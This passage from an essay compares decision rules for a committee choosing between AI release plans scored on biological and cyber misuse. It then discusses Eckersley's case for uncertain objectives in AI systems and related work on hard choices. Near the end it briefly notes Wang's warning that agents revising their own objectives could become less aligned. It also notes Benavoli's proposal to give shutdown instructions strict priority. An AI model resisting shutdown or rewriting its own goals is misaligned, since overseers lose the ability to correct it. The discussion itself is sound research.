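PROMETHEE I ranks one plan above another only if the first does at least as well on both flows and better on one. B has the higher outgoing flow, but A has the lower incoming flow, so neither ranks above the other. PROMETHEE II subtracts each plan's incoming flow from its outgoing flow and ranks all the plans by the difference, which puts A first.

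The net flows from that subtraction put the plans in the same order as a weighted sum with the same weights, because no two plans differ by more than four points on any hazard. A wins because 0.5 is more than 1.5 times 0.3. The partial version, PROMETHEE I, has a different weakness, which is that its ranking of A and B can depend on a plan the committee would never choose. If the committee removes D, which is such a plan, A does better than B on both flows and ranks first.

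### Security and regret

When admissible options conflict, Levi considers security, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. If the ratio of biological to cyber weight runs from 1 to 1.9 and the other two weights are fixed at 1, A's highest total is 12.8 and B's is 13.6, so A is more secure.

But the committee could just as well fix the biological weight at 1 and let the cyber weight vary from about 0.53 to 1. The ratios between the weights are the same as before, yet A's highest total is now 11 and B's is 10, so B is more secure. The rule compares totals calculated with different weightings, and those totals have no common unit. The rule works better when the uncertainty is about facts and all the losses are in one unit.

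Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, instead picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret on a hazard is its score minus the best score available on that hazard. Between A and B, A's largest regret is 3, on cyber misuse, and B's is 2, on biological misuse, so the rule picks B.

Now add plan G, with scores of 0, 9 and 3.

| Plans available | Largest regret of A | Largest regret of B | Largest regret of G | Choice |
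|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | – | B |
| A, B and G | 3 | 4 | 6 | A |

G's biological score of 0 raises B's regret enough to switch the choice to A. G has by far the largest regret, so the rule doesn't choose it. Anyone who can add a plan to the list can therefore change the result without wanting that plan to win.

### The closest complete ordering

Nishimura and Ok (2024), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, ask which complete ranking is closest to a partial one. For every possible shortlist of options, they count the options that are maximal under one ranking but not the other, then add up the counts. The closest complete ranking is the one with the smallest total. They prove that it keeps every comparison in the partial ordering.

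For the four release plans, the closest ranking ties A and B at the top, with C and D tied below them. It differs from dominance on only two shortlists, {B, D} and {B, C, D}, where it rules out D because it places B higher. It doesn't help the committee choose between A and B.

The answer changes if the list contains every possible combination of whole-number scores for biological and cyber misuse. Nishimura and Ok prove that, on such a square grid, the closest ranking adds the two scores. B then wins because its total is 7 rather than 8. This again gives the two scores equal weight, although nobody chose that weighting. Nishimura and Ok give a similar result for sets of items, where the closest ranking counts the items in each set, but they say this isn't an argument for ranking sets that way in practice. The count is a poor guide if some items matter more than others, and so is the sum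 of the scores if one hazard matters more than the other.

### Who has to prove the case?

When release and withholding are unranked against each other, the default applies. The default is to withhold the system if the developer has to show that release is better, and to allow release if a regulator has to show that withholding is better.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has most of the evidence, can run more tests, and profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk. If the developer waits, it can usually still release the model later, but it may not be able to take the model back after releasing it.

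The main objection to precaution is that it can also harm people. A withheld model might have helped researchers find a drug a year earlier. Nobody can name the people the drug would have saved, so they are easy to leave out of a risk assessment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction has risks too.

A defender of the burden of proof can reply that it determines who must produce the evidence, and doesn't assume that withholding is safe. The developer can meet the burden by showing that the benefits, including the deaths a release would prevent, outweigh the harms under every reasonable weighting. This is a good reply when waiting does little harm, but it is weaker when people die during the delay, since those deaths can't be undone either. It would help if a decision to withhold expired after, say, six months, so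 that the committee had to reconsider the case with an estimate of the harm the delay had done.

A burden of proof on release doesn't separate A from B, because both are releases.

### Leaders, votes and lotteries

A named executive could choose A, publish the reasons and answer to the public for the result. This makes someone accountable but adds no information about the risks. The choice depends on the executive's private judgment of how the hazards compare rather than on a published weighting.

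A majority vote between A and B always produces a winner if an odd number of members vote. The members don't have to agree on weights, or even have any. But three members from the biosecurity team and two from the cybersecurity team might well choose A, and replacing one member could reverse the result. A citizens' panel, in which randomly selected members of the public hear from experts before deciding, would give some say to people who bear the risk. But it could take months, and the organisers' choice of experts could influence the verdict.

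A coin toss gives the people exposed to each hazard an equal chance of getting the plan that is safer for them. The draw should include only A and B, because a draw among all four could pick C. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that randomising cuts the link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which makes the agent less accountable. That matters less for a committee, which can still answer for holding the draw and for the plans it included.

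### Eckersley's proposal for AI systems

An AI system that makes high-stakes decisions can face unranked options too. Eckersley (2018) argued that systems making such decisions about human lives should have uncertain objectives rather than objective functions in the strict mathematical sense, which rank every pair of outcomes.

MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical* uses a military example to describe two kinds of ordering. In a partial ordering, the system ranks saving friendly soldiers or friendly civilians above saving enemy soldiers, but does not rank the first two groups against each other. In an uncertain ordering, the system has several complete rankings, each with a probability. Eckersley suggested that such a system could show people several options and their trade-offs. A medical system might offer one treatment that maximises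 lifespan, one that minimises suffering and one that minimises cost.

The argument draws on impossibility theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, gives one such theorem. Compare a group of very happy people plus one person whose life is slightly bad with a larger group whose lives are all barely good. Three plausible conditions together imply that the first outcome is better:

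- Sparing one person a slightly bad life can't justify reducing a large enough number of very happy lives to barely good ones.
- There is some number of very happy people whose addition is at least as good as adding any number of people with barely good lives.
- If two groups are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that group is better.

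Two more conditions imply that the second outcome is at least as good:

- A loss to the best-off can be made up for by gains to enough of the worst-off, if everyone ends up equal.
- Adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones.

No transitive ranking can satisfy all five conditions. The proof doesn't assume that every pair of populations is ranked, so a system can't avoid this result just by leaving some pairs unranked. It also has to give up some verdicts that the conditions require.

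Eckersley turns such results into statements about uncertainty. If every complete ranking violates at least one of n conditions, the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, so at least one condition is violated with probability 1/n or more. With five conditions, that is at least 20%. In a partial ordering that violates no condition outright, at least two conditions must remain in doubt. If only one were in doubt, settling it favourably would satisfy them all, which the theorem rules out.

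Some philosophers dispute the theorems. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, explains that six later theorems by Arrhenius assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one. Roger Crisp's example of the composer Haydn and an oyster casts doubt on this assumption. Each extra day of mild pleasure makes the oyster's life slightly better, but perhaps no number of days could make it as good as Haydn's. A ranking that gives strict priority to goods such as love and autonomy can satisfy every condition of the sixth theorem. But Thornley also proves versions for risky choices, using conditions about slight increases in risk, and a ranking with strict priority can't satisfy all of those conditions.

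Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, share Eckersley's safety concern about utility functions that value only outcomes, but argue that the theorems don't apply to functions that also depend on mental states. They acknowledge that nobody has specified how to combine such functions across a society. So even if they are right about one person's values, a committee's disagreements would remain.

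A system also has to recognise a hard choice before handing it over, and Wang argues that current AI agents can't. A list of undominated options doesn't show whether the options are unranked or equal. Two options can also both be on the list when the choice between them is obvious, as with preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Wang suggests building ranking by admissible weightings into the agent, using several reward models with slightly different weights. When the models rank the options differently, the agent flags the choice as hard. Wang doesn't test whether this is technically feasible.

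Handing the choice to people works well when there is time. In one of Wang's examples, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, identified the undominated ones and left the final choice to policymakers. A self-driving car can't stop to consult someone each time it faces a hard choice, so it may have to pick at random. Wang also considers letting agents settle hard choices by revising their own objectives, as people do, but warns that this could make them less aligned and harder to interpret. Benavoli and colleagues, who also want AI systems to allow for unranked options, would give a shutdown instruction strict priority over every task. A system that couldn't rank two tasks would then still have a reason to stop when told to.

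### Does every decisive rule bring weighting back?

Spizzirri (2025) objects in *The Specification Trap* that partial orderings only postpone the problem. A system that acts must pick one of the undominated options, which requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or human judgement. A rule can still always decide without weighing the hazards, since it can break ties arbitrarily.

That stronger claim is false. Choosing the plan that comes first in the alphabet always produces a decision, in this case A, without comparing any hazards. The claim is true of rules that respect dominance and rank every pair of plans using only the hazard scores. Any such rule must treat A's two-point biological advantage as more important than B's three-point cyber advantage, less important, or equally important, and each of these is a trade-off between the hazards.

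| Remedy | Result for A and B | Does it weigh the hazards? |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRE (65% majority, four-point veto) | A | Yes, through vote shares and vetoes |
| PROMETHEE II | A | Yes, here exactly as a weighted sum does |
| Security | A or B, depending on which weight is fixed | Yes, through the range of weightings |
| Minimax regret | B, or A if G is available | Yes, a point counts the same on every hazard |
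| Closest complete ordering of the four plans | Tie | No, but it doesn't decide |
| Keeping the plan already in use | Whichever that is | No |
| Majority vote | Depends on the voters | Only if the voters do |
| Coin toss | Either | No |

Spizzirri thinks that if a system breaks ties arbitrarily, we can no longer claim that it follows human values. This goes too far if the tie-break applies only to options that survive the ranking. A coin toss between A and B can never produce C or D, so it respects every comparison that people were able to justify. Spizzirri also objects that human judgement doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, but much less serious for a committee that decides on a few releases a year.

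A developer could still bring back its preferred weighting through its choice of rule. It can get A by adopting PROMETHEE II with the weights used here, or B by adopting minimax regret and leaving G off the list. It should therefore choose the rule, and decide how plans get onto the list, before anyone scores the plans.
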